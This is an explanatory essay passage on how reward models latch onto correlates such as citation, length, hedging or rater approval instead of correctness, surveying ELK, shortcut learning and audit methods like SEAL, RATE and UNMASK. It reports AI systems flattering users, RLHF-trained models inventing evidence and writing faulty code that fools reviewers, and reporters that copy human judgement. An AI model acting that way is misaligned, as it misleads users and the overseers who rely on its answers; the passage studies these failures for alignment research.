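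Which feature training picks also depends on the model's existing associations. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on factual questions, which benefit from web search, and mathematics problems, which benefit from running code. They attached an irrelevant marker to one group of questions. When the marker resembled a label from a web index and accompanied the factual questions, adding it to school mathematics problems raised the rate of pointless searches from 0.9% to 40.1%. Markers resembling computer code, attached to the same factual questions, raised the rate by at most 3.5 percentage points. Every marker predicted the type of question equally well, so the difference came from what the model already associated with each marker.

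Markers attached to the mathematics problems created almost no shortcut. The agents had hardly improved at those problems during training, and Yang and colleagues conclude that a shortcut forms only once an agent has learned to use the tool well. They base this conclusion on a single comparison of two tasks. As with GPT-2, the trained system was a policy.

### Scale

Training can also favor a feature because it is large in the input. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is to the network. They generated data from two features, one of which agreed with the label 90% of the time. The other, the shortcut, agreed equally often or, in most cases, less often, but they could multiply its size in the input. When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the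 larger one. When the shortcut was magnified enough, networks relied on it even though it was the worse predictor.

The effect also appeared in images containing a coloured square and a coloured circle. A standard image network relied more on the circle when it covered more of the picture, even if the square's colour predicted the label better. If the effect extends to text, which the experiments did not test, the counterpart of a large object might be a trait that spans a whole answer, such as length or heavy formatting, whereas a factual error may occupy a single word.

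Linear models were relatively unbiased in these tests because Hermann and colleagues used features that sometimes disagreed. A linear model can learn from those disagreements how much weight to give each feature, and it can offset a large input with a small weight. In the earlier citation example the features never disagreed, so citation's share of the lead depended on its units and changed when they were doubled. In the experiments, adding even one hidden layer of nonlinear units produced a bias despite the disagreements, and deeper networks were more biased. A mathematical analysis of very wide two-layer networks, using several simplifying approximations, gave the same contrast between linear and nonlinear networks.

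### Whether larger models choose better

We have good reason to expect larger reward models to do better. A small model that has not learned why leaves change colour cannot score explanations for their truth, so it has to score them on their appearance. A larger model is more likely to have learned the answer, so it can at least score for correctness. The RoBERTa experiments also suggest that more pretraining can move a model from superficial rules to the intended ones. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions tended to use the meaning of sentences on two tasks where the original GPT-3 tended to use shallow features such as shared words. But these results concern the amount and type of training, which a developer can change without making the model larger.

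The direct evidence on size is less encouraging. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models became 5.6 points more accurate on summaries as they grew from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, but models from different pretraining runs still disagreed about the chosen outputs. Christian and colleagues compared Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters with Gemma models of up to 27 billion and found that the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" generally widened with size, although these were language models that had not yet had reward training. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, earlier experiments with a simulated rater showed that policies over-exploit learned rewards whatever the size of the reward model or its training set.

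Tien and colleagues also varied the size of their networks. Results improved steadily with reward model size only on the feeding task, which had the largest dataset. In one comparison, a larger network was closer to the true reward on the training attempts (an EPIC distance of 0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on the situations that policies reached (0.707 against 0.598), because the extra capacity went into fitting the training attempts. These networks were not pretrained, so they lacked the knowledge that might help a large language model.

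Increasing model size therefore seems to help when it makes the intended concept easier to use relative to its correlates. Even a small language model can detect citations, so a larger one can improve more at judging correctness than at detecting citations. That improvement may still be too small to change which feature the reward model scores.

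## When the labels fit the rater's judgement better than the intended concept

In the citation example the raters made no mistakes, so correctness and citation were tied: both fitted the training labels equally well. Real raters do make mistakes, and some of those mistakes are predictable. A preference label records what a person approved of, so a reward model that predicts approval also gets the mistaken labels right, while a model that scores only correctness gets them wrong. Approval is then a favoured correlate, meaning one that fits the labels better than the intended concept does. (This is a failure only where approval is not itself the standard, which the Euthyphro question showed to be true of correctness but perhaps not of being funny.)

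### Five per cent of predictable errors

Suppose raters choose the correct answer in 95% of pairs. In the other 5%, the wrong answer flatters an opinion the user has expressed, and the raters choose it every time. One reward model always gives the higher score to the correct answer, and another always gives it to the answer raters will approve of. In both models, the higher score exceeds the lower by 2.94, which means a 95% chance of being chosen under the Bradley-Terry formula. The table compares the two models on these labels, on labels without errors, and on labels where the 5% of errors are random.

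| Labels | Matched by the correctness model | Matched by the approval model | Approval model's advantage in total loss, 1,000 pairs | Approval model's advantage in total loss, 100,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% random slips | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% predictable errors | 95% | 100% | 147 | 14,722 |

Predictable errors quickly distinguish the two models. If five of 100 pairs are mislabelled in a predictable way, the recorded choices are 19^5, or about 2.5 million, times as probable under the approval model. Random slips don't distinguish the models, because neither can predict a slip and so both make the same predictions.

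Here, more data from the same raters strengthens the evidence for the wrong model. In the earlier example of a 98% match, more data favoured correctness because the raters' errors were unrelated to citation.

A preference for simple rules can offset the approval model's better fit until the dataset contains enough errors. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the approval rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the correctness rule. At these leads, the correctness rule needs about 4.2 extra bits for each predictable error, so it loses its advantage after about 2,350 errors. At an error rate of 5%, a dataset of about 47,000 pairs contains that many. Because the limit is on the number of errors and not their share, a larger dataset needs cleaner labels to keep the correctness rule ahead.

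### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the same problem with an imaginary vault. An AI system protects a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. A network called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show if the system carries out a plan, and people judge the forecast video. A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or tampers with the camera, can produce a video that looks fine. Yet the predictor must have represented the tampering somehow, or it could not have forecast the video.

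Developers could therefore add a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They would train it on people's answers in cases simple enough for people to be confident. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result:

- The direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
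- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the plan, and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator both answer every simple case correctly. If a plan fools people, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. They correspond to the correctness model and the approval model above. They fit perfect labels equally well, but any systematic error in the labels makes the human simulator fit better, because it can reproduce the error. Christiano and colleagues observe that simulating a human is in some sense the correct way to produce the labels, since humans produced them.

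*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that a reporter could also fit all the training answers by reasoning in its own way, answering more questions than a human could but fewer than the direct translator. Showing that the reporter doesn't exactly copy human judgement therefore wouldn't establish that it tells the truth.

### Better data and its limits

Christiano and colleagues propose a training method and then look for a possible case in which it fails. They first try to collect answers that the human simulator would get wrong.

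A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person might think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer considers only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that copies the observer would be marked wrong. But a reporter that checks all hundred flaws, as an extremely thorough person might, would get full marks and still miss an attack that relies on physics no person understands.

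AI assistants might teach people the missing physics, but training a network to use a fact may take much less computation than training assistants to discover and explain it. A developer with a limited budget could therefore end up with a predictor that uses facts nobody has explained.

People could instead label the videos using whatever model of the world makes the best predictions. That model might contain nothing recognisable as a diamond or a robber. In that case, it would predict the camera's picture very well, but people wouldn't know how to use it to answer the question about the diamond.

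### Penalties on the human simulator

If two reporters give the same answers in training, a developer can try to favour one by adding a penalty based on their structure. Christiano and colleagues consider several such penalties.

| Penalise a reporter for | Why this might favour the direct translator | How the human simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It needs only a dictionary between two sets of concepts, not a whole model of human reasoning | The dictionary grows with the predictor, but human reasoning stays the same size |
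| Computation time | It can look up what the predictor has already worked out | If the training questions are easy, simulating a person may be quicker than searching a vast predictor |
| Relying on what the predictor computes last | It can read the diamond's fate before the predictor has finished the video | What people will believe may be settled before what happens is settled |
| Working with many different predictors | Its dictionary fits only one predictor | It can check for the expected predictor and output nonsense for any other |
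| Inconsistent answers across similar cases | True answers fit together | It can learn to look consistent to the people checking |

The clearest example of the third row is a robber who disables the camera first and decides later whether to steal the diamond. Once the camera is disabled, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the robber may still steal it. A reporter that stops at the earliest settled answer would report that the diamond is safe.

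These counterexamples vary in strength. Christiano and colleagues think the penalty on computation time offers more hope than the earlier proposals, because a set of sufficiently hard training questions might make direct translation the fastest way to answer. They also describe their argument against consistency checks as far from conclusive. A follow-up, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, discusses proposals that test whether a reporter helps to predict people. A scrambled human simulator might not help with such predictions, so the test would not distinguish it from a direct translator.

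The argument is entirely theoretical and sets an unusually high standard. A proposal fails if it breaks in any possible case, however unlikely, because the researchers want a method that would still work for systems far more capable than people. They say it is not obvious which reporter training would find. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%. The argument gives good reason not to assume that training will produce a truthful reporter, but it does not estimate how often training would fail to.

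### How many errors are too many

Christiano and colleagues mostly assume perfect labels and explain why in an appendix. A method that favoured the direct translator when the labels were perfect would still favour it if the labels contained few enough errors. The 2,350 errors in the invented example above are a margin of this kind. Tied reporters leave no such margin, so Christiano and colleagues regard the tie as the more fundamental problem.

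They suggest several ways to stay inside the margin:

- Developers could count an answer as wrong only when a person is confident that it is clearly worse than an alternative.
- An AI critic could point out how the person might be mistaken, so that more of the doubtful cases go unlabelled.
- Developers could look for the few labels with an unusually large influence on the trained reporter, then recheck them or throw them out.

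The required accuracy may be extreme. To collect a billion labels without a single error, people would need an error rate of about one in a billion. Christiano and colleagues think this might be achievable with enough care, especially if people can focus mainly on the influential labels. It looks much harder for ordinary chatbot data, where raters often disagree. Many of those disagreements could involve predictable errors, though disagreement alone doesn't show that they do.

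### Whether a natural concept can win anyway

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner (2022) imagines a network that already has a concept of a diamond because it has learned about the world from large amounts of data and from imitating people. Trainers let it control a robot, reward it for approaching diamonds, and penalise it for approaching a sapphire, five chairs, or a white shiny object that is not a diamond. Turner expects the resulting updates to strengthen a simple rule, built from the existing concept, that makes the robot approach when a diamond is near.

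A few mistaken rewards would not ruin the training. If a trainer accidentally rewards the robot while it is near a wall, that might slightly strengthen a habit of turning around near walls. Turner expects the desired motive to weaken smoothly as mistakes accumulate, with some sudden drops when it is already weak. The aim is a system with a strong interest in diamonds, though it may have other interests too.

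The main objection in the discussion of the post is that some labelling errors are systematic. For example, if a good glass copy fools the trainers, they will reward the robot for approaching it. "Looks like a diamond to the trainers" then fits every reward, unlike "diamond". Turner replied that the network starts training with a concept of diamonds but has never encountered the trainers' labelling, so early in training it has no concept of that process to build on. The critic answered that the network doesn't need one, because a single simple pattern in the errors is enough. The critic added that the desired rule is also more complicated than it seems, since it combines the concept of a diamond with concepts of approaching and of the robot itself.

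Another comment on Turner's post warns about rewards that are mistakenly too high, which optimisation tends to find and exploit. Turner answers that reinforcement learning does not intelligently search for the behaviour with the highest reward, because the network learns only from what it tries. A robot that has come to seek diamonds and ignore glass might never collect the mistaken reward. The commenter also doubts that early learning has such lasting effects in very large networks, where each update changes little. Turner's argument depends on these effects, and the exchange does not settle whether they occur.

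The reply about what the network tries is weaker for a reward model. A robot's behaviour affects which rewards it receives, but a reward model learns from a fixed set of labels, and every mistaken label adds to its loss. The claim that the network has no concept of the labelling is also doubtful here. Most chatbot reward models are pretrained on plenty of text that people wrote to persuade or please one another, so they probably represent what people find convincing before they are trained on any preference labels. But Turner's point about slips holds, as the second row of the first table shows. Training might also stop after a reward model has learned correctness but before it has learned the exceptions.

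*[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?* applies the objection to honesty. It describes a hypothetical chatbot with a component that learns to predict human reward and can read the chatbot's internal beliefs. This component could mark down text that conflicts with the chatbot's beliefs, which would favour honesty, or text that conflicts with the user's beliefs. The chatbot needs to represent both sets of beliefs to predict how the user will reply, so the two rules are about equally complex.

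Training then favours whichever rule better predicts the rewards. When a false statement goes unnoticed and earns a high reward, training weakens the honesty rule, which predicted a low one. Training also weakens the honesty rule when the user wrongly rejects a true statement. The author presents this as a toy model with a component trained from scratch, and says that current language models do not work this way. The author thinks that starting from human reasoning probably helps make current models mostly nice, but that more reinforcement learning might erode this advantage.

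### Sycophancy as learned approval

Sycophancy is the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a mistaken opinion. We would expect it if raters favour agreement and a reward model learns to predict their judgements. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed existing preference data and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one. These errors are systematic, so they belong in the third row of the first table.

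People may not notice such errors even when the answer concerns their own lives. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than humans did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received sycophantic advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the sycophantic responses higher in quality, so training labels based on those ratings would favour sycophantic answers. The experiments do not show that training on approval made the 11 models sycophantic. Personal conflicts also seldom have answers as definite as those in arithmetic.

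A more direct test compares a model before and after training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models with a standard RLHF procedure, without trying to make them deceptive. The tasks were questions about long reading passages and programming problems, both with known correct answers. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an output was correct, and the researchers compared their judgements with the known answers.

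After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems. On the reading questions, the trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence for wrong answers. On the programming problems, they wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and passed the simple tests people tended to run.

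This is good evidence that optimising for approval can raise approval without raising correctness, but it does not show what the reward models computed. Rewarding detailed arguments and plausible quotations could have produced the same outputs, even if the reward models did not represent anyone's beliefs. People with more time or better checking tools would presumably have caught more of the errors.

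This problem appeared in a widely used product when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update made the model noticeably more eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

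The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. OpenAI published no figures and made several changes at once, so its account of its own mistake cannot establish how much the ratings contributed. Sycophancy also tends to go with longer answers, which complicates attempts to remove either one.

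OpenAI's tests before the release show why a correlate that raters favour is hard to catch. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Such a trial also measures approval, so it would favour a sycophantic model for the same reason the ratings did. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy, and it released the update based on the favourable results.

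## How to tell which feature a reward model scores

To find out which features a reward model scores, researchers test features the developer already suspects or search for ones nobody has thought of. In both cases, a high score may come from something that accompanies the feature, so correlates can cause errors in these tests, as they did in training.

### Regressing scores on labelled features

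The simplest method is to label the features of many answers and see which ones go with high scores. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, divide the features into target features, which the designer wants the score to reflect, and "spoiler" features, which the reward model may pick up by accident. They then fit the formula

score = constant for the prompt + sum of β for each feature that the answer has + error.

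A feature's β, which they call its imprint, estimates how many points the feature adds when the other labelled features stay the same.

The study used 160,800 preference pairs that Anthropic had released for training helpful and harmless chatbots. It compared two reward models from the OpenAssistant project, one trained only on other data and a later one also trained on these pairs. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every answer for 19 features. The targets were helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 features, called spoilers, included eloquence and positive sentiment.

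The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier model to 2.09 in the later one, whose scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on the pairs therefore seems to have moved the score towards harmlessness, a target, and partly away from eloquence, a spoiler. The later model still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of the pairs, including 8% that the earlier model had ranked correctly.

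Some of those disagreements may be due to mistakes by the raters. GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured the human choice in 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked as the raters did, but in only 34% of those that both ranked the other way. These figures exclude the many pairs in which its labels favoured neither answer. Either the human labels were noisy, as Revel and colleagues suggest, or the language models share a mistaken idea of what is helpful and harmless, but the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

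A regression can also attribute reward to the wrong feature. Suppose half of the answers in a sample are correct, half cite a source, and the two features agree on 98% of answers. The reward model gives 2 points for a citation and none for correctness. If the developer labels only correctness, the regression gives correctness an imprint of 1.92, almost the full 2-point effect of a citation.

Labelling both features would solve this problem in a large enough sample, but the standard practice of removing features that the others predict too well can bring it back. Revel and colleagues remove features with a variance inflation factor above 5. The factor is 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features explain. In the example it is about 12.8, so they would remove either correctness or citation, and the regression would attribute the effects of both to the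 one that remained. If the features always coincide, no regression can separate them.

The labels are another weakness. When Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B relabelled 1% of the data, their harmlessness labels largely matched GPT-4 Turbo's, but some of the labels for sentiment and eloquence were uncorrelated. The fall in eloquence's imprint therefore depends on how GPT-4 Turbo labelled eloquence.

Revel and colleagues also had Mistral 7B reword 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. The share that the later reward model ranked correctly fell from 74% to 71%. Of the five features they tracked, only sentiment significantly predicted which pairs switched to the wrong order. When the preferred answer became less positive, the odds of a switch were 13% higher. The effect is small and relies on one of the unstable labels, but changing the text gives better evidence than finding a correlation in existing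 text.

### Scoring counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair consists of two versions of one output that are meant to differ in a single feature. To test for citation, a developer can take an answer that cites a source, delete the reference, and score both versions. In the running example, the correctness model gives them the same score and the citation model scores the second version 2 points lower. Averaged over many answers, the difference is called the average treatment effect:

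effect = average of [r(answer with the feature) − r(the same answer without it)].

Editing an answer works even if citation and correctness coincide in all the original answers, because the edit changes one without the other. Most features are harder to remove than a reference, so researchers usually ask a language model to rewrite the answer, and it tends to change more than they asked. A rewrite meant to lengthen an answer may also add an example, soften the tone or introduce a mistake.

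In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) measured how far such side effects can distort the result. They added typing errors only to the film reviews that began with a vowel. Scores from FsfairX, the open reward model from the autumn leaves example, should fall with typing errors but not depend on the first letter. One misspelt review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and corrected the spelling without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

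They correct for this by rewriting the text twice. GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, and this second rewrite also scored −5.6. Both rewrites had correct spelling, so comparing them gave an effect of zero. As the researchers misspelt a larger share of the words, the single-rewrite estimate and a simple comparison of average scores both became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

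The double-rewrite correction assumes that unwanted changes are the same on average in both directions and that they affect the score separately from the feature being tested. If every rewrite gains 2 points for tidier prose, that gain cancels out. But if lengthening an answer also adds a useful example worth 1 point, and shortening it removes the example, the measured length effect will be 1 point even if the reward model's score doesn't depend on length.

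It is also unclear what changing only the length of an answer means, because a rewrite can add padding, which contains no information, or further explanation, which does. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the instruction helps determine which attribute the rewrite changes. They have no objective measure of whether a rewrite is good enough, so people have to read the rewrites and judge them.

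Opposite effects can cancel out in an average. If a reward model adds 2 points for a citation in medical answers and deducts 2 points for one in jokes, the average effect is zero in a sample with equal numbers of each. Adding a feature to answers that lack it can also have a different effect from removing it from answers that have it. A developer who fears that a policy will start adding citations needs to know the effect of adding them.

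On several leading reward models, the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much smaller when measured with the double rewrite than with a simple comparison of average scores. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of the simple method. FsfairX was more accurate on pairs where the better answer was longer, but those pairs differed in more than length, so length bias may not explain the difference. Results from the double rewrite also suggested that a model the company NCSOFT designed to correct FsfairX's biases had improved less on length than it first appeared, and might have begun to penalise complexity.

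### Length, format and wording

Early studies found that reward models often gave long answers high scores whether or not they were helpful. Developers responded by curating their training data, and some newer models have the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They collected a correct answer and a wrong answer of similar length for each of a set of school mathematics problems. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. A language model then expanded the correct answers to an average of 477 words.

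A reward model that ignores length should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or long. All five models had a significant gap between the two cases. The oldest, an OpenAssistant model, was no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually scored the correct answer higher when it was long. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was long, sometimes scoring a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Lengthening the answers could have introduced other flaws, and the test covers only school mathematics. Still, the results suggest that reward models don't necessarily favour long answers.

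Fein and colleagues found a more uniform bias against expressions of doubt. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some otherwise unchanged answers. All five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with the hedge. Hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Because this test adds a fixed phrase instead of having a language model rewrite the answer, it avoids most of the unwanted changes that the double rewrite has to correct.

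A flaw in RewardBench allowed an unusually clear test of whether reward models score correctness or formatting. In every mathematics item, the better response gives its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the worse response gives it under the heading "# Answer". Correctness and the box are coextensive in that part of the benchmark. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) swapped the two formats and left the mathematics unchanged. Accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. This suggests a mixture of the two, since accuracy would have fallen to 0% for a model that scored only the format and would not have changed for one that scored only correctness.

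The format swap is one of 28 transformations in reWordBench, which are designed to change the wording or presentation of RewardBench items without changing which response is better. Others paraphrase the text, add typing errors, put quotation marks around both responses or rename the variables in a program. Wu and colleagues tested seven scoring models and three generative judges, all near the top of RewardBench at the time. These models lost substantial accuracy, and some fell below chance. The following figures are for a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained in the standard way.

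| Type of prompt | Accuracy on the original items | Accuracy on the transformed items | Drop from paraphrasing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 points |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 points |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 points |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the model lost most of its advantage over chance on the transformed difficult chat items. Some of the drop may reflect real changes in meaning, because Wu and colleagues do not guarantee that paraphrases and typing errors preserve the meaning exactly. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) later reran the benchmark to evaluate a method that trains on counterfactual pairs.

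A reward model that doesn't score the intended concept could still pass a benchmark that checks whether paraphrases get the same score. For example, a paraphrase of a well-referenced falsehood is still false and keeps its reference, so a model that scores citations instead of truth would give both versions the same score and pass perfectly.

### Searching for correlates nobody suspected

All the tests so far need someone to name a feature first. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates that step for text classifiers, which sort texts into categories. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short function that returns true or false for any text. The system keeps a pattern if it is associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another part. It then edits the pattern out of some texts, uses a second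 language model to check that the meaning is preserved, and tests whether the classifier's prediction changes.

The last step matters because a classifier may not rely on a pattern in its training data. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, ten patterns passed the statistical tests. BERT, an early language model, relied on nine, and the related RoBERTa relied on six. Neither relied on a pattern that combined "always" or "every" in one sentence with "never" or "no" in the other, although it raised the odds of the label "contradiction" tenfold. In an audit of 100 edits, 94 preserved the correct label.

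Ravuru and Srivastava also searched RewardBench 2 for patterns that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. In the part that tests whether answers stay on topic, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned length, formatting or other structure rather than particular words, and these were associated with rejected answers. In the safety part, an apologetic refusal had an odds ratio of 161. In the part about following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns survived.

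This part of the study did not test a reward model, so its results show which correlates the benchmark contains but not which ones any model scores. The paper nevertheless describes the results as recovering known reward-model biases. In the safety part, refusing may also be what makes an answer right, so refusal language is not clearly a spurious feature.

Such a search is still useful for choosing tests. If rejected answers tend to be long, a reward model can do well on that part of the benchmark just by marking down long answers. This might help explain how models that penalise wordiness reach the top of the rankings, though neither study tested the idea.

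He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, start from a reward model's scores instead. They train a language model to read two answers, one of which the reward model scored higher, and to describe in ordinary words what might account for the gap. Each proposed explanation then faces two tests:

- The ADD test puts the feature into the lower-scoring answer, whose score should rise.
- The REMOVE test takes the feature out of the higher-scoring answer, whose score should fall.

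The researchers use explanations that pass both tests as preferred examples to train the explainer further. They then evaluated the explainer on 300 new pairs, with three explanations for each, and repeated this for three reward models and three versions of the explainer. Between 38% and 48% of explanations passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without special training.

The explanations worked much better for identifying which answer had scored higher. A language model given only an explanation and the two answers picked correctly 82% to 92% of the time. An explanation can therefore describe a real difference between two answers without naming what raised the score, just as a correlate can track the score without being the feature that the reward model uses.

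In one example, the problem is to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, and the correct answer is v = −1. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B gave 4.8 to a step-by-step answer that concluded v = 24, and 2.4 to a bare answer of v = 4. Both are wrong, so correctness cannot explain the preference. Adding steps to the bare answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing the steps from the other answer lowered its score by 3.6.

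Other examples don't isolate one feature. One rambling answer to the question of why cattle can fly seemed to say both that cattle have wings and that they cannot fly. The explainer's hypothesis was that the reward model, from the Skywork series, gave direct answers higher scores. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised the score from 0.3 to 3.0. But the new sentence also corrected the confusion, so the score could have risen because the answer was more accurate.

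Using both tests gives some protection against side effects. If the rewriting model improved the spelling every time, the score would tend to rise in both tests, and the explanation would fail the second. But adding a feature usually lengthens a text and removing it shortens it, so many different explanations could pass both tests if the reward model scored only length. He and colleagues instructed the rewriting model to preserve length as far as possible. Two language models rated its edits above 9 out of 10 on average, but one of them had also written the edits.

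When the researchers applied the explainer to 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B and filtered the results, six suspicious preferences remained. The model seemed to favour padding, formal wording, restating the user's situation, covering extra topics, assertive phrasing and precise-looking margins of error. A developer listing standard biases would probably have included padding but might not have thought of restating the user's situation.

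### Looking inside the model

A developer can also examine what a reward model computes before it produces a score. In many reward models the last step is a weighted sum, which *BiasReducer* (2026) writes as

r = w · h + b.

Here h is a list of numbers that the network has computed from the prompt and answer, w gives each number a weight, and b is a constant. In a toy model with h = (correctness, citation) and w = (0, 2), the first number represents the answer's correctness, but its weight is zero, so the score depends only on the citation. As with the addition networks, finding a representation of the intended concept does not show that the score depends on it.

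Removing the representation is a better test. Fein and colleagues averaged h over wordy correct answers and over concise correct answers, and treated the difference as the direction in which the model represents wordiness. If p is that direction, scaled to length 1, they replace h with

h − (p · h)p,

which deletes whatever h contains along p. The score changes by −(w · p)(p · h), so it stays the same if w gives the direction no weight. In the reward models they tested, the deletion reduced the gap between wordy and concise answers. A similar deletion reduced the penalty for hedging. The scores had therefore been using those directions.

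The result still depends on which answers define the direction, so inspecting a network's internals still requires good counterfactual pairs. If a developer computes a "correctness" direction from the original citation data, where the correct answers are the cited ones, it points equally towards correctness and citation. Deleting it from the toy model lowers the score of a correct, cited answer from 2 to 0, and the developer might conclude that the model scores correctness. Fein and colleagues avoided this mistake by comparing wordy and concise answers that were all correct.

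A negative result is also hard to interpret. If deleting one direction has no effect, the score may still use the feature in some other form. Deleting one direction did little to reduce sycophancy or the models' tendency to favour or penalise the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues suggest that each of these biases depends on a combination of features.

Sparse autoencoders let a developer search a network without naming a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rebuild h from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them for each text. He and colleagues cite two recent studies that apply the method to reward models. Someone still has to name each direction by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. If all of those texts are correct and cite a source, the direction could be named for either property.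 The score may not depend on the direction even if the name is right, so the developer must also change the direction and see whether the score moves.

### What passing every test leaves open

A failed test can settle more than a passed one because a single counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, as Aristotle observed about definitions. If deleting references from 1,000 answers changes no score, that rules out a citation bonus only on those answers. The model might still reward citations in answers to legal questions if the sample included no such questions. A policy trained against the model will also produce answers unlike those in the sample, so the model needs testing under optimisation too.

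Testing more features does not remove the difficulty, because any finite set of tests leaves some features fixed or entangled with the ones it varies. A reward model that scores the intended concept and one that also adds points for some untested feature can give the same results on every test. Automated searches find more features to test, but UNMASK can find only patterns that fit into a line of code, and RewardExplainer can find only differences that its language model detects in the pairs it reads. Each method can therefore rule out only correlates that someone has named, and only over the cases tested.

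Revel and colleagues measured how the OpenAssistant reward model's score related to harmlessness, eloquence, sentiment and other features, but they did not ask GPT-4 Turbo about length. Fein and colleagues later found that the same model favours long answers.

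## Adding information that separates the concept from its correlate

Correctness and citation stay tied in the running example because no training pair sets one against the other. A developer can add pairs that do. In the two-weight calculation, a correct answer gained a points and a cited one 2b, and the smallest weights that gave a lead of 1 in every training pair were a = 0.2 and b = 0.4. Suppose the developer adds pairs in which a correct answer without a citation beats a wrong answer with one, and asks for a lead of at least 1 there too. The weights now have to satisfy

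a + 2b ≥ 1 and a − 2b ≥ 1.

Adding the two conditions gives 2a ≥ 2, so a must be at least 1. The smallest weights are a = 1 and b = 0, so citation no longer affects the score. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a formal sense in which such data are strictly more informative. They distinguish every pair of reward functions that the old data distinguished, and additional pairs.

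Other additions have different effects. In the last row of this table, the score has a third feature, length, which is 2 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. Its value is the same for both answers in each original pair.

| Pairs added to the original data | New condition | Smallest weights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, uncited beats wrong, cited | a − 2b ≥ 1 | a = 1, b = 0 |
| Correct, cited beats wrong, cited | a ≥ 1 | a = 1, b = 0 |
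| Correct, cited ties with correct, uncited | 2b = 0 | a = 1, b = 0 |
| Wrong, cited beats correct, uncited (a rater's mistake) | 2b − a ≥ 1 | a = 0, b = 0.5 |
| As in the first row, but the correct answer is also longer | a − 2b + 2 × (length weight) ≥ 1 | a = 0.56, b = 0.22, length 0.44 |

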